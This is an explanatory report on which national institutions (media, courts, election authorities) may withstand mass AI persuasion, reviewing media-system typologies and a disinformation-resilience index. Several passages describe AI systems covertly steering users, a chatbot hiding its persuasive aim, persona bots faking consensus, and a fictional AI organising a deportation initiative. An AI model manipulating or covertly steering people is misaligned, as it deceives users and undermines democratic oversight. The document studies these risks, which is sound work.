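# Which national institutions will withstand mass AI persuasion and which will not

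## What mass AI persuasion is and how countries' media systems differ

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through text, speech or images that an AI system produces. It becomes mass AI persuasion when it targets a large share of a country's public at a cost per person close to zero. The AI systems vary little between countries because a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the leading models. A voter in Finland can use much the same chatbot as a voter in Hungary or Brazil. Countries differ far more in who owns the television channels, whether a court can order a platform to remove something, how fast the election authority (the commission or court that runs elections and certifies results) can act, and whether the losing side believes the authority when it acts. These differences may help explain why one country's institutions hold and another's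 fail when both face the same AI systems.

Scholars have compared national media for decades, mostly by looking at newspapers and television. Their findings apply to AI only if we separate exposure (whether people encounter a message) from persuasion (whether it changes their minds). The conditions that help falsehoods spread are not necessarily the ones that make voters easy to persuade. In a country where people distrust the news and loathe the other party, a false story may spread widely but persuade almost nobody, because nearly everyone who hears it has already decided. In a calm, trusting country, the same story might not spread far, but citizens might still be open to a good argument from a chatbot.

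### Persuasion, manipulation and disinformation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people, for profit or for political ends. *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) distinguishes it from misinformation, which people publish without meaning to mislead. In practice the two overlap, since users share planted falsehoods in good faith.

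Persuasion, manipulation and disinformation are distinct, though public debate tends to treat them as one thing. A chatbot can persuade without hiding anything. In Cornell University experiments reported in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), chatbots swayed participants who knew they were talking to an AI. Manipulation can also fail to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It concealed its purpose for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Disinformation can circulate widely without any demonstrated effect. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording spread in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss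 rigging the vote. The political scientist David Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that it "potentially" swayed a very close contest, but he doesn't estimate how many votes it changed.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and found that the number of manipulative cues a model used did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Results also differed among the three countries, so a test on Americans may not predict how Indians will respond. Regulators who count manipulative cues are therefore measuring attempts at manipulation rather than its effects. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is much harder to establish before an election than after one.

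### Four channels

AI persuasion can reach the public through chatbots that argue openly, assistants that covertly steer the people who already use them, large volumes of synthetic content and fake accounts, and false material that chatbots pick up and repeat. Each route mainly strains a different institution.

Open argument is the channel researchers understand best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The advantage seems to come from how much text the AI can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead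 over debaters they had coached. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

Persuasive chatbots test political parties first, because a party with a strong case and good volunteers could lose to one with a better chatbot. They also test news organisations, especially public service broadcasters (publicly funded broadcasters that are meant to be independent of the government of the day). Nobody can check 300 words of claims at every turn of a conversation, so voters need another source that is independent of whoever set up the chatbot. Chatbots' reach is limited because people have to want the conversation. In the last week of September 2026, as the US midterm elections approached, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to company figures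 that Velez and colleagues cite.

Covert steering does not depend on users seeking out politics. The company behind an assistant changes its standing instructions or training so that it favours some sources or arguments over others. In a crude and obvious case in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues carefully tested a subtler version in their stealth experiment, which had 3,160 participants and used a topic that could come up naturally in talk of jobs and money. Four in ten of the people assigned to the steered chatbot still never came across the topic. Users of the steered version rated it as more biased than others rated the ordinary one, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more effect but would be easier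 to catch.

Regulators and courts are responsible for catching this steering. It has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the chatbot the same questions every week and look for a shift in its answers. But an audit achieves little in a country that cannot make a foreign company respond to it. The media scholar Daniel Hallin (2020), in *Comparative Research, System Change, and the Complexity of Media Systems*, points out that the European Union can impose rules on technology platforms that countries in Latin America or Africa cannot. The reassuring result also warrants caution, because the experimenters told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A determined company could remove that restraint and train its chatbot for persuasion.

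Floods of synthetic content make an opinion look more popular than it is, so no single post has to win an argument. Humprecht and colleagues describe how older bots did this by inflating likes and shares. Generative AI adds accounts that each write their own text, in the right dialect, with a plausible life story. Altman reports that persona bots and synthetic content appeared on an unprecedented scale in India's 2024 general election. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the researcher Robb Willer worried that foreign or domestic actors might use artificial agents around the 2026 midterms to drive Americans further apart. Election authorities and the courts above them may have to decide within days whether a surge of support is genuine, who paid for it, whether it broke the rules and whether the result can stand,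 and they can lose the public's trust by doing too little or too much.

Evidence on the fourth channel is thin. Someone publishes material for machines to read, hoping that chatbots will find it in a web search or absorb it in training and then repeat it in their own neutral voice. Marketers call the general practice "generative engine optimization". Velez and colleagues did not test it, but they suspect that biased sources could have a larger effect than the instructions they gave their own chatbot. They cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026 on politicians who try to change what chatbots say about them. The national institution that matters most here is the news industry, because it supplies material that chatbots use. Where many independent outlets publish in the national language, a chatbot has good material to draw on. Media capture, the control of outlets by a government or its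 allies through ownership, money or pressure, presumably makes that material worse for chatbots much as it does for human readers.

### Hallin and Mancini's three models

Most attempts to say which countries have strong institutions of this kind start from *Comparing Media Systems* (Hallin and Mancini, 2004), a study of eighteen democracies in Western Europe and North America. A media system is roughly the lasting pattern of relations between a country's news media, state, parties and market. Hallin and Mancini compare these systems on four dimensions.

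Media systems differ first in their press markets, particularly in whether newspapers ever reached a mass public or stayed with an educated elite. They also differ in the ties between media and parties, which the book calls "political parallelism". These ties include both formal links and the looser tendency of outlets to mirror a country's political divisions. The third difference is journalistic professionalism, the degree to which reporters follow their own standards. Where it is weak, owners, parties and governments can use outlets as political instruments. The fourth is the state's role as owner, funder and regulator.

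Countries' positions on these dimensions tend to cluster, and the book distils the clusters into three models.

| | Liberal | Democratic corporatist | Polarized pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | United States | Finland | Italy |
| Press market | Medium circulation, early mass commercial press | High circulation, early mass press | Low circulation, press for a political elite |
| Ties between media and parties | Weak; mostly neutral commercial press | Historically strong, now fading | Strong; much commentary and advocacy |
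| Professionalism | Strong, with little formal organisation | Strong, with formal self-regulation | Weaker; outlets often serve as political tools |
| Role of the state | Limited; the market dominates | Large, with protection for press freedom; subsidies and strong public broadcasting | Large, with periods of censorship and, later, abrupt deregulation |

As the last row shows, Finland and Italy both have states that intervene heavily in the media, so state involvement alone cannot explain why one system might be sturdier. Hallin and Mancini emphasize rational-legal authority, meaning that officials apply published rules instead of rewarding friends. Press subsidies could make newspapers obedient, but they generally have not in countries that award them by clear criteria. The same reasoning ought to apply to an agency with the power to remove AI-made content.

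The models are "ideal types" that real countries fit only loosely. Britain, with its fiercely partisan press and strong public broadcasting, could be placed between the liberal and democratic corporatist models, and France is between the democratic corporatist and polarized pluralist ones. The book's limited coverage is a greater problem for any forecast. Its eighteen countries include Finland and the United States but not Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Taiwan or Brazil, and it warns against applying its models elsewhere without modification. Hallin has since worked on Latin America, where relations between media and government change so often that it may make more sense to think of a country as moving between models than as belonging to one.

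The typology is usually criticised for describing Western media before social platforms. Paolo Mancini (2020), in *Comparing Media Systems and the Digital Age*, largely accepts this criticism, since the book gave new media only a few lines. He also argues that digital communication weakens the institutions on which the typology rests, as scattered individuals take over work that parties and newsrooms once did. Audience figures support the criticism. Across 48 markets, the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) put weekly use of social media and video networks for news at 54%, ahead of news organisations' own sites and apps (51%) for the first time. Weekly use of chatbots for news was 10%.

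Hallin defends the older approach by arguing that new media develop differently in different countries. Sometimes the technology shapes them in much the same way across borders, but they may also copy the habits of the national media system or fill gaps that it left. Hallin's best evidence is that the old news organisations tend to dominate online too in northern Europe, where they were strong, while digital newcomers do relatively better where the old outlets were weak. If that remains true, a country's media history still has some predictive value for AI.

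Others have revised the typology. Efrat Nechushtai proposed in 2018 that the United States had become "polarized liberal", a hybrid with partisan media and weaker professionalism. Hallin finds this plausible but offers another reading, that fragmented commercial markets produce partisan outlets because political identity is a good way to capture a niche. In that reading, the change began with talk radio and cable television, well before social media. *Media systems in the digital age*, a 2022 comparison of thirty countries, added measures such as online news use and media freedom and again found three groups. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Comparing media systems in the digital age*, followed the original eighteen countries from 2010 to 2023 and found new variants of the old models, with some countries shifting between them. Humprecht and colleagues studied disinformation directly. They identified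 seven national conditions that can weaken resilience to it, and used measures of such conditions to sort eighteen Western democracies into three groups. The four dimensions have held up better than the country labels, and they are most useful as questions to ask about a country, including one that the 2004 book left out.

### What it means to withstand

To withstand mass AI persuasion, an institution has to keep its independence, go on doing its job, and hold enough public trust that people accept what it produces. People have to accept an election authority's certified result, the parties to a case have to obey the court's ruling, and supporters of rival parties have to treat a public broadcaster's news as broadly true. Resilience is a wider idea, which Humprecht and colleagues treat as a characteristic of a whole society. A society might cope well even after one of its institutions has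 failed, if others can do its work.

An institution can meet one of these conditions and miss another. A broadcaster may keep its audience, and even the audience's trust, after a government has installed loyal editors, but it has lost its independence. Altman imagines the opposite problem in a fictional European country in 2029. An AI system drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and organises the signatures, while artificial personas debating across thousands of online forums create an illusion of popular consensus. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Every procedure has worked, yet the country falls into a constitutional crisis with violent protests. The story is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but it shows why working procedures are not enough to conclude that an institution has withstood AI persuasion.

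Averages can hide political divisions in trust. Across 26 countries with significant public service news, 37% of people told the Reuters Institute that such news has a positive effect on life in their country, and 22% said the effect is negative. But in the United States, Germany, Spain and Britain, the answers of people on the left and right differed very widely. An institution that only one side trusts is poorly placed to convince the other side of unwelcome news.

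Whether an institution withstands mass persuasion is also separate from whether the better side wins. If fake accounts help a demagogue win, but the election authority counts honestly and certifies on time and the losers concede, the authority has withstood it, even though voters may well have been fooled. If a court keeps the demagogue out of office on grounds that half the country regards as a pretext, and that half stops obeying its rulings, the court has failed, even if the outcome is welcome. There is no agreed threshold for "enough" trust, so whether losing candidates concede and whether governments comply when a court rules against them are better guides than approval ratings.

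## An index of resilience to disinformation and its test in Central Europe

Nobody knows until after an election whether the losers will concede and the government will obey the courts, so forecasters need something they can measure beforehand. One possible measure is the index of resilience to disinformation that Humprecht and colleagues built in 2020 from their seven national conditions. The index predates generative AI and deals with falsehoods rather than persuasion in general, but it is specific enough to test. Other researchers have since tried it elsewhere, including in four Central European countries where politicians or their allies had gained control over parts of the press.

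### The seven conditions

Two of the conditions, populism and polarization, are political. Populist politicians divide society into honest people and a lying elite, and they often accuse journalists of inventing stories. Humprecht and colleagues argue that this rhetoric shares much with partisan disinformation, including suspicion of experts and a taste for conspiracies, so people exposed to more of it should encounter more falsehoods. Polarization works through party loyalty, because people who dislike the other party's supporters tend to believe and share stories that flatter their own side, and they distrust the fact-checkers who correct them.

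Political scientists call this dislike affective polarization, to distinguish it from disagreement over policy. The index doesn't really measure it, because its polarization scores are based on experts' judgments of how far opinions differ on major political issues and how differently online outlets present the same events. The scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which academics rate the state of democracy in each country.

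Three conditions concern the media. People who distrust the news look elsewhere, often to sites that publish disinformation. Public service broadcasting should help by informing people about public affairs, which makes falsehoods easier to spot. It may also improve commercial channels, which have to spend more on original content to compete for the same viewers. Shared audiences matter because, if most of the country follows the same few news programmes, someone who picks up a false story online has a good chance of hearing it contradicted.

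The last two conditions are economic. A large advertising market attracts people who invent stories for money, such as the Macedonian "fake news factories" of the 2016 US election. Heavy social media use helps those stories spread, because many people go there for entertainment and share things without checking them.

The argument about market size may be out of date. It depends on a false story costing so much to produce that it needs many readers to pay for itself. AI systems can now write fluent Finnish or Hungarian for almost nothing, so a small language probably protects a country less than it did in 2018. The argument also never fit people who spread falsehoods for political reasons, because they don't need to make a profit.

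### How a country gets its score

The seven conditions are measured in different units. Trust, for example, is a percentage of survey respondents, while market size is a number of internet users. Humprecht and colleagues put them on a common scale by converting each one into a z-score, which is the country's distance from the average of all the countries, divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from that average). They then reversed the sign wherever a high number means less resilience, so that a higher score always means more.

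The table below does this with invented figures for an imaginary country. It uses one measure for each condition, while the real index averages two or three for most.

| Condition | Country | Average | Standard deviation | z-score | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist vote | 25% | 15% | 10 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Polarization (0–4) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Trust in news | 55% | 45% | 10 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
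| Public TV's market share | 40% | 25% | 10 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Share using the top outlet | 60% | 50% | 10 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Internet users | 10 million | 30 million | 40 million | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Social media use for news | 54% | 50% | 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+1.5** |

An average country would total zero, so this one looks fairly resilient. But in the total, any strength can offset any weakness. Here a strong public broadcaster more than makes up for a large populist vote, which may or may not be true in practice. The scores are also relative, so they wouldn't change if AI made every country worse by the same amount. They also wouldn't change if the government put its own people in charge of the public broadcaster, as long as viewers kept watching.

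Humprecht and colleagues grouped countries by their seven separate scores rather than by the total. To measure how far apart two countries were, they squared the difference on each score and added up the squares. They started with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the differences within groups. They stopped at three groups because another merger would have combined countries that were too different.

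The largest group contains Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. They have comparatively high trust in news and low polarization, and the index rates them as resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain form a polarized group with lower resilience. The United States is alone in the last group, and Humprecht and colleagues consider it the most vulnerable country.

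Squaring the differences helps explain why the United States ended up alone. Two countries that differ by one unit on all seven scores are 7 apart, while two that differ by three units on a single score are 9 apart. One large difference can therefore outweigh several smaller ones, and the United States was the only very large market in the sample. Its weak public media, fragmented audiences and low trust also set it apart, but part of its isolation reflects the size of its population.

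Countries in the resilient group could still be vulnerable to disinformation. Humprecht and colleagues themselves cite Britain, where disinformation was a major problem in the 2016 Brexit campaign even though the BBC had a wide reach and was highly trusted.

### How much the index explains

Humprecht and colleagues then tested whether the seven scores predict reported contact with falsehoods. They used a 2018 Reuters Institute survey that asked people whether in the past week they had come across "stories that are completely made-up for political or commercial reasons". The model explained 83% of the variation between countries. Higher trust in news, lower social media use and a smaller market were each associated with less reported contact, and all three associations were statistically significant.

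The results for populism and public broadcasting were in the expected direction, but too weak to count as evidence. Contrary to expectation, people in less polarized countries and in countries with larger shared audiences reported *more* contact with made-up stories when the other conditions were held constant. Neither of these two results was significant, and the one for polarization may come from overlap among the indicators. Countries with low polarization also tend to have high trust (the correlation is 0.66), and with so few countries a regression can hardly separate the effects of the two.

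The paper reports its test as F(7,16), but the second number is wrong. It should be the number of countries minus the number of predictors (7) minus one, which is 10 for 18 countries. A value of 16 would require 24 countries. The analysis most likely covered 17 countries, since France appears in none of the three groups and the paper's table of correlations also gives 17. The 16 is then probably the total degrees of freedom (17 − 1), printed in place of the residual degrees of freedom (17 − 7 − 1 = 9).

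The other figures fit this explanation. With 7 and 9 degrees of freedom, the printed F value of 11.996 implies that the model explains 90% of the variation, or 83% after the usual correction for the number of predictors. So the mistake looks clerical, and the 83% seems to be the corrected figure. The correction matters a lot here because, with only 17 countries, seven columns of random numbers would on average appear to explain about 44% of the variation.

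A more serious weakness is that the outcome is self-reported. Someone who believes a made-up story won't report having seen one, and someone who distrusts journalists may count accurate stories as made up. *Distributed Discovery of News and Perceived Misinformation Exposure* (Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) separates perceived from actual contact for this reason. It notes that 54% of American internet users in one survey said they had come across misinformation in the past week, while research on actual circulation suggests that misinformation reaches small audiences. Low trust and high reported contact may therefore partly reflect the same attitude.

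Humprecht and colleagues also used an outcome that doesn't depend on the public's own reports, V-Dem experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread at home. Polarization and shared audiences were now associated with disinformation in the expected direction. But the model explained only 40% of the variation, and only populism and social media use were significant. The paper doesn't report the full results or whether the 40% is a corrected figure. If it isn't, the model did no better than random numbers would. Trust, one of the strongest predictors of what the public reported, was no longer significant.

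Chan and colleagues tested the framework on a much larger scale, with survey answers from 91,061 people in 46 countries, including Brazil and Taiwan. People reported seeing more false or misleading information, about both politics and Covid-19, in countries where more of the population shared news on social media, and less where trust in the media was higher. Populism was associated only with reported exposure to Covid-19 misinformation, and public broadcasting only with exposure to the political kind. Polarization on its own correlated strongly with reported exposure to political misinformation (0.69), but this link disappeared once the model included the other conditions.

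Differences between countries accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest was among people in the same country. National conditions still matter to an election authority, because it deals with the whole electorate, but they do little to predict which voters will come across falsehoods.

### Trust in captured media

The index counts trust in the news as a source of resilience, which assumes that the news is trustworthy. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) examines countries where it may not be. The study leaves out the United States and Canada and adds Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, for a total of 20 European countries. Most of its data describe the years around 2018, when allies of Viktor Orbán's government controlled most of the Hungarian media and Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, had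 taken over the state broadcaster.

They first tested the original seven conditions on these 20 countries. Only social media use was still significant. Market size no longer had a clear effect, which suggests that the earlier result had depended on the United States.

Poland's score revealed a problem with the index, which counted the country's high trust in news as a strength although V-Dem's experts rated the Polish media as much less free than the Czech or Slovak media. In 2018, 48% of Poles trusted the news overall, compared with 34% of people in Slovakia, 31% in Czechia and 29% in Hungary. Hungary is a less clear example. Peißker and colleagues describe it as relatively trusting too, but that is true only of the outlets that people chose for themselves, which 52% trusted.

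The index's measure of shared audiences raised a similar difficulty. The most-used outlets in Hungary and Poland were RTL Klub and TVN, foreign-owned channels independent of the government. Their large audiences probably made both countries more resilient, but the index would have given the same credit if those viewers had all been watching government propaganda.

Peißker and colleagues therefore added two conditions. Their media capture index combines expert ratings of censorship, self-censorship, bias, the range of political views online and how far major outlets criticise the government. A higher score means *less* capture. Slovakia has 0.80, Czechia 0.64, Poland 0.32 and Hungary 0.10. The civil society index covers how freely citizens' organisations can work, how many people take part in them and how often crowds turn out in support of democracy. The researchers also switched to another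 database of populist parties, which raised the measured populist vote in Czechia from 20% to 48%, so a country's score can depend a good deal on which parties are counted as populist.

With these changes, the 20 countries fell into five groups:

- Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, which closely resemble the original resilient group
- Belgium and Switzerland, where audiences overlap less, probably because people don't all speak the same language
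- Britain, France and Germany, which have larger markets
- Czechia, Greece, Italy, Slovakia and Spain, the polarized group
- Hungary and Poland, with captured media and weak scores for civil society

Hungary came last, with good scores only for its shared audiences and small market. Slovakia did best of the four newcomers and ranked in the middle of the table. But Slovakia abolished its broadcasting licence fee in 2023, and the following year Robert Fico's government closed the public broadcaster and replaced it with a new one. A new government can change some of the conditions the index measures before researchers publish their results.

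Peißker and colleagues argue that trust helps only where the media are free. If the government controls the news, people who trust the news are easier to deceive. To test this, they let the effect of trust vary with the capture index. In their model, each additional unit of trust changes reported contact with disinformation by:

−0.302 + 0.365 × capture index

The units are standard deviations, and zero is the average of the 20 countries. Where the media are one unit freer than average, the effect of trust is −0.302 + 0.365 = +0.063, which is practically nothing. Where they are one unit more captured than average, it is −0.302 − 0.365 = −0.667, so trust goes with much less reported contact. Peißker and colleagues conclude the opposite, that high trust and high capture together go with more exposure.

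The next table adds the effect of capture itself (−0.589 per unit of the index) and shows the model's predicted contact for four kinds of country. Zero stands for a country average on both conditions.

| | Captured media (index −1) | Free media (index +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust (−1) | +1.26 | −0.65 |
| High trust (+1) | −0.08 | −0.53 |

Captured media are associated with more reported contact with disinformation, but the worst combination is captured media and low trust. If a high score on the capture index meant more capture, that would explain the contradiction, but the paper's correlations make this unlikely. High scores go with a strong civil society (0.70) and less reported disinformation (−0.72), as expected if a high score means free media. Peißker and colleagues write that trust matters less "as media capture increases". This is true of the index score, but trust matters more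 as capture itself increases, and the confusion may have started with that wording.

Their argument could still be right, because the outcome measured is again what people say they have seen. A Pole who trusted the state broadcaster would probably not have called its false reports made-up stories. Successful propaganda would therefore lower the share of people who report seeing them. In 2018, 28% of Poles said they had seen made-up stories, compared with 36% of Czechs, whose media were freer, and 42% of Hungarians, whose media were captured but who trusted the news less. These data can't show whether trust protects people from disinformation or keeps them from recognizing it.

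The argument rests on how captured outlets behave, and the evidence on that is better. Peißker and colleagues cite Griffen (2020), who found little Russian disinformation in Hungary because the public broadcaster was in effect serving the same purpose. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, in *Beyond online disinformation*, also stress that disinformation doesn't come only from the internet. A forecaster who sees high trust in the news should first find out who controls the news outlets.

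The regression is weak evidence either way. It has ten predictors for 20 countries and explains 95% of the variation, but ten columns of random numbers would explain about 53% on average. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.365 estimate runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.69, so the real effect might be close to zero. The published tables also seem to contain errors. Slovakia scores exactly 0.221 on three of the four civil society measures, where its neighbours score between 1.55 and 3.97. The regression table doesn't mark social media use as significant, although its coefficient is more than five times its standard error.

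### Who passes false stories on

In *The sharing of disinformation in cross-national comparison*, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues surveyed people in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States about their willingness to spread false stories. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties weakened resilience across countries. Extreme political views made a difference only in some countries, and low education only in others.

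One of the posts that the researchers showed participants claimed that China had developed the coronavirus as a bioweapon. According to the University of Zurich, one in four Americans could imagine sharing it, but only one in ten people in Switzerland could. We would expect this gap from the index.

The findings on trust are harder to reconcile with the index. *Complicating the Resilience Model* (Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie, 2022) surveyed 6,068 people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada in February 2021. When asked whether they had ever shared misinformation on social media, even by accident, 22% of Americans said yes, compared with 18% of people in France and Canada and 12% in Britain. Everywhere except Canada, people who trusted the national news media more were more likely to say yes. The odds rose by about a quarter with each step up a five-point scale of trust. Watching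 or listening to the BBC, France Télévisions or Canada's CBC made no clear difference to sharing.

This doesn't prove that trust makes people careless. People can only admit to sharing a falsehood after learning it was false, and those who follow trusted news may be more likely to find out. A country's average level of trust can also have a different effect from one person's trust. Where most people rely on sound news, fewer false stories may reach anyone, including those who trust nobody.

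Boulianne and colleagues tried to avoid relying on people's own judgment of whether they had seen disinformation. They asked whether people had heard of five false stories about Covid-19, regardless of whether they believed them. In all four countries, more trusting people had heard of more of the stories. That could be because news outlets had reported on the stories to debunk them, a possibility the researchers raise about the CBC. Americans were no more aware of the stories than similar people in Britain or Canada. The French were slightly more aware, but one of the five stories was about a protest in Paris.

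The United States looks less exceptional in these results than in the index, and Boulianne and colleagues suggest treating Britain as the exception instead, for its high resilience. The index also leaves out a defence that Americans have, which is their use of fact-checking sites. Boulianne (2026), in *Generational Differences in Digital Resilience in Four Countries*, found that Americans use these sites more than people in Britain, France and Canada do, which she attributes to the large number of sites about American content.

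### Forecasting contact and forecasting votes

The index is most useful for forecasting where people will encounter falsehoods. Social media use is the best single predictor. It predicted exposure in the original test, remained significant when experts supplied the outcome measure, and was associated with greater willingness to share falsehoods in all six countries of the later survey. For AI, this applies most directly to large volumes of synthetic content and fake accounts, which spread through the same channels as older disinformation. A country where much of the public gets and shares its news on social media should expect more of that content to reach voters.

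Humprecht and colleagues did not design the index to predict changes in opinions or votes, and none of these studies measured either. In *What makes audiences resilient to disinformation?*, Kont, Elving and colleagues (2024) reviewed 95 studies of individuals. They define a resilient person as someone who questions or recognises a falsehood and then neither believes nor shares it. They list influences including thinking style, emotions and knowledge, which national scores for trust or market size measure poorly. But the studies they reviewed are little help in comparing countries, because three quarters of the samples came from crowdsourcing platforms and the United States was the main source of research.

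A country's rank therefore doesn't predict how many votes an AI campaign would move. The index doesn't cover a chatbot that argues openly from accurate facts, because such a chatbot spreads nothing made-up. To measure how much it changes people's opinions, researchers have to record those opinions before and after people talk to it, in more than one country.

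## Where countries stand now on trust, polarization, public broadcasting and AI use

Most of the data behind the index describe the years around 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and several conditions that the index counts as strengths have since weakened. Most of the newer figures come from two large surveys. The Reuters Institute asks people in 48 markets about their news habits every year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asks how much people trust public institutions. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers 33 member countries and five candidates, most of them surveyed in autumn 2025.

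The United States and Hungary did not take part in the OECD survey, and Taiwan is not an OECD member. The Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026 and published the result in *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world*. The British news figures below come from *DNR 2026* (2026), a digest of the Reuters Institute's survey for publishers.

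| | Trust in news, 2026 | Weekly use of chatbots for news, 2026 | What people use chatbots for in news | Trust in national government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 63% | – | – | 47% (2023), fairly stable since |
| United States | – | –, but not rising | – | 27% (2026) |
| Hungary | Low, no figure | – | Checking sources ranks high | Not surveyed |
| Romania | Low, no figure | – | Checking sources ranks high | Well below 40% (2025) |
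| Taiwan | – | – | Mostly getting the latest news | Not surveyed |
| Brazil | – | – | Mostly follow-up questions | 38% (2025) |
| Canada | – | – | Mostly summaries | 50% (2025) |
| Poland | – | – | – | Below 50% (2025) |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 4% | Mostly summaries | Below 50% (2025) |
| Survey average | 37% | 10% | Mostly follow-up questions | 40% (2025) |

A dash marks a figure this report lacks, though someone may have measured it. The report also lacks three indicators for all nine countries: V-Dem's polarization scores, public broadcasters' funding per head and their audience share. The Reuters Institute publishes the percentage of people who use each broadcaster for news in a given week, but this can't replace audience share because someone who watches for two minutes counts the same as someone who watches every evening.

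### What the trust figures measure

The Reuters Institute recruits people online and sets quotas for age, gender and region so that each sample resembles the national population. Online recruitment misses people who don't use the internet, which is a smaller problem in Finland, where 94% of people are online, than in countries where many older or poorer people are not.

Its main question concerns the news in general, which can hide people's trust in particular outlets. Only 30% of Britons trust most news most of the time, yet 59% consider the BBC trustworthy, and 57% say the same of its commercial rival ITV. The two questions use different scales, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. A voter who despises the tabloids and relies on the BBC can truthfully say that they distrust the news. The index would count that answer as a weakness, even though the voter can check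 what a chatbot told them against the BBC.

The OECD asks people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10 and counts anyone who answers 6 or more as trusting. In most countries, the polling company Ipsos collected the answers online, using quotas. Finland's national statistics office ran the Finnish survey, so small differences between Finland and other countries may partly reflect this difference in method.

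A bigger difficulty is that trust in government partly measures approval of whoever governs. According to Notes from Poland's *Poland records second lowest trust in government in OECD* (2021), trust in the Polish government stood at 21% in 2015, when Law and Justice came to power, and passed 50% in 2017. It then fell sharply in 2020, the year of the pandemic and of the largest protests since the end of communism. Trust more than doubled while the government was taking over the state broadcaster, so it would have been a serious mistake to read the increase as a sign of resilience.

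The picture in Brazil is less clear. Trust rose from 26% in 2022, under Jair Bolsonaro, to 38% in 2025, under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The change of president may explain part of this, but satisfaction with administrative services also rose, from 32% to 50%, according to the OECD's country note on Brazil (2026). Trust is 53 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say in what the government does than among those who don't, while the gap between the most and least educated is only 7 points.

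In the United States, by contrast, trust fell from 40% in 2022 to 33% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. In Finland it fell 14 points between 2021 and 2023, according to an earlier country note (OECD, 2024). The pandemic seems to have raised trust temporarily in many countries, so 2021 may be a misleading starting point.

For an election dispute, trust in the courts would be a more useful measure. Across the OECD, people trust courts, police and armed forces more than governments. In Brazil, 45% trust the courts and 20% trust political parties. The OECD's text gives no separate figure for Romania, but trust averaged about a quarter across the five candidate countries. If Brazil is at 38%, the other four (Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Peru) must average roughly 22%. In a Romanian poll from January 2026, described in Marica's *Survey*, the Church ranked first at about 64% and Parliament ranked last.

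Trust in governments to regulate AI is also limited. In an OECD survey, 42% of people in member countries and 34% in the candidate countries thought their national government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately.

### Distance and dislike

Five or more experts typically rate each V-Dem indicator, and the newest scores describe 179 countries as of 31 December 2025. Expert ratings can cover countries that have no good surveys, but each score reflects what a few specialists believe about a whole population, and those specialists may all rely on the same news sources.

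The index uses V-Dem's question about disagreement over issues, which measures ideological polarization. Another V-Dem question is about whether society has split into hostile camps whose supporters avoid each other at work or at family gatherings. That is much closer to affective polarization, and Our World in Data's *Political polarization score (central estimate)* (2026) has data on it up to 2025. Anyone updating the index should at least try the second question in place of the first.

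Ideological differences between parties and hostility between their supporters don't always go together. *Fear and Loathing Across Party Lines (Also) in Europe* (Reiljan, 2020) measured hostility using surveys in which people rate how much they like each party. Hostility was strongest in central-eastern and southern Europe, where it exceeded the American level, and milder in the north-west. Some western European countries had wide ideological differences without much hostility, while hostility in central-eastern Europe could be intense even where the parties had similar policies.

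Partisan dislike has risen in some countries and fallen in others. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, compares how warmly people in twelve wealthy democracies felt towards their own party and towards the others over about four decades. The gap grew most in the United States, grew less in five other countries, including Canada, and shrank in the remaining six, including Britain. All twelve countries adopted the internet and then social media during this period, so digital media alone can't explain the American increase. The data stop around 2020 and leave out Hungary, Romania, Poland, Taiwan, Brazil and Finland.

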